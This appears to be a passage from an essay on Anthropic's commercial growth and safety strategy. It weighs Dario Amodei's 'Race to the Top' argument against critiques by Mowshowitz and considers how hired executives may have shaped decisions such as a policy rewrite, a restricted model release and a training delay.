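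The founders may also have changed less than the critics think. They left OpenAI to train large models and do safety research on them, which always required staying near the frontier and raising a lot of money. They may have dropped the promise to pause because it conflicted with that plan. Competition had also become much stronger since 2023, so it is hard to tell whether the founders were responding to their rivals or to their own commercial success.

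### The case for a rich safety company

Amodei replies that Anthropic can make the whole industry safer by competing successfully, which he calls a "Race to the Top" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). In his account, Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competitors copy it because they want the same employees and customers. When people accept jobs at Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in it.

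On this view, commercial success should help because revenue pays for the most capable models and for safety research on them, and because a leading company has more influence over its competitors and governments. Amodei also said at the listing that a stronger financial position made Anthropic more determined to do the right thing.

Amodei admits that leading the industry also speeds it up. Mowshowitz's main objection, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), is that Anthropic encourages rivals to race for more powerful AI as well as for better safety. Mowshowitz accepts that the effect on recruitment is real and usually good, but he notes that even Amodei thinks a company can set an example without leading, though less effectively.

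Anthropic's history partly supports this objection. The company credits its safety policy with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks, and California and New York later put the idea into law. The first version of the policy came out in 2023. Anthropic earned about 800 times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2023. Its most successful influence therefore began before it was rich, although its later size may have helped persuade legislators.

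The Mythos decision best supports Amodei's case, because Anthropic had a finished model it could have sold and gave up part of its lead. But Anthropic may have had less choice than it seems, since releasing a powerful hacking tool could have led to lawsuits or government action. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company for some choices that required substantial sacrifice and calls others deeply disappointing.

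The critics' best evidence is the February rewrite, in which the founders gave up a restriction on their own future decisions and cited competition as the reason. The staff transfers are better evidence for Amodei than his essays, because engineers working on security can't build products at the same time. The call to slow down would support him much more if Anthropic accepted a long delay while its competitors continued.

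### Where the hired executives were

The table sets the people who spoke publicly beside the hired managers whose work each decision probably affected most.

| Decision | Main public voices | Hired executive named as taking part | Managers probably most affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy rewrite, February | Kaplan, Karnofsky, a board member | None | Rao and Smith |
| Restricted release of Mythos, April | Dario Amodei | Krieger, in one press account | Smith and Krieger |
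| Staff transfers, from the summer | Dario Amodei, for the later moves | None | Patil and Vora |
| Call to slow down and training delay, September to November | Dario Amodei | None | Rao and Patil |

The executives must have been involved in some of this. Rao's team plans computing purchases around expected growth, so it would have needed to know about a six-week delay and could have estimated its cost. Patil's organisation is responsible for security, and someone there must have advised on how long the improvements would take. Smith's staff had to deal with customers who wanted Mythos and couldn't have it.

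Advice of this kind can settle a question before it reaches the person who formally decides it. If Patil had said that the security work needed three months, Dario Amodei would have found it hard to announce six weeks. If Rao had warned that a longer pause would alarm lenders, the founders might never have seriously considered one. No evidence shows that either conversation took place, but companies rarely publish such discussions, and a manager who disagreed with the chief executive would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

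Rao's part in the dispute with the Pentagon is public only because an investor later described it to Bloomberg. He helped protect a costly decision, so there is no reason to assume that the executives' private influence always favoured revenue.
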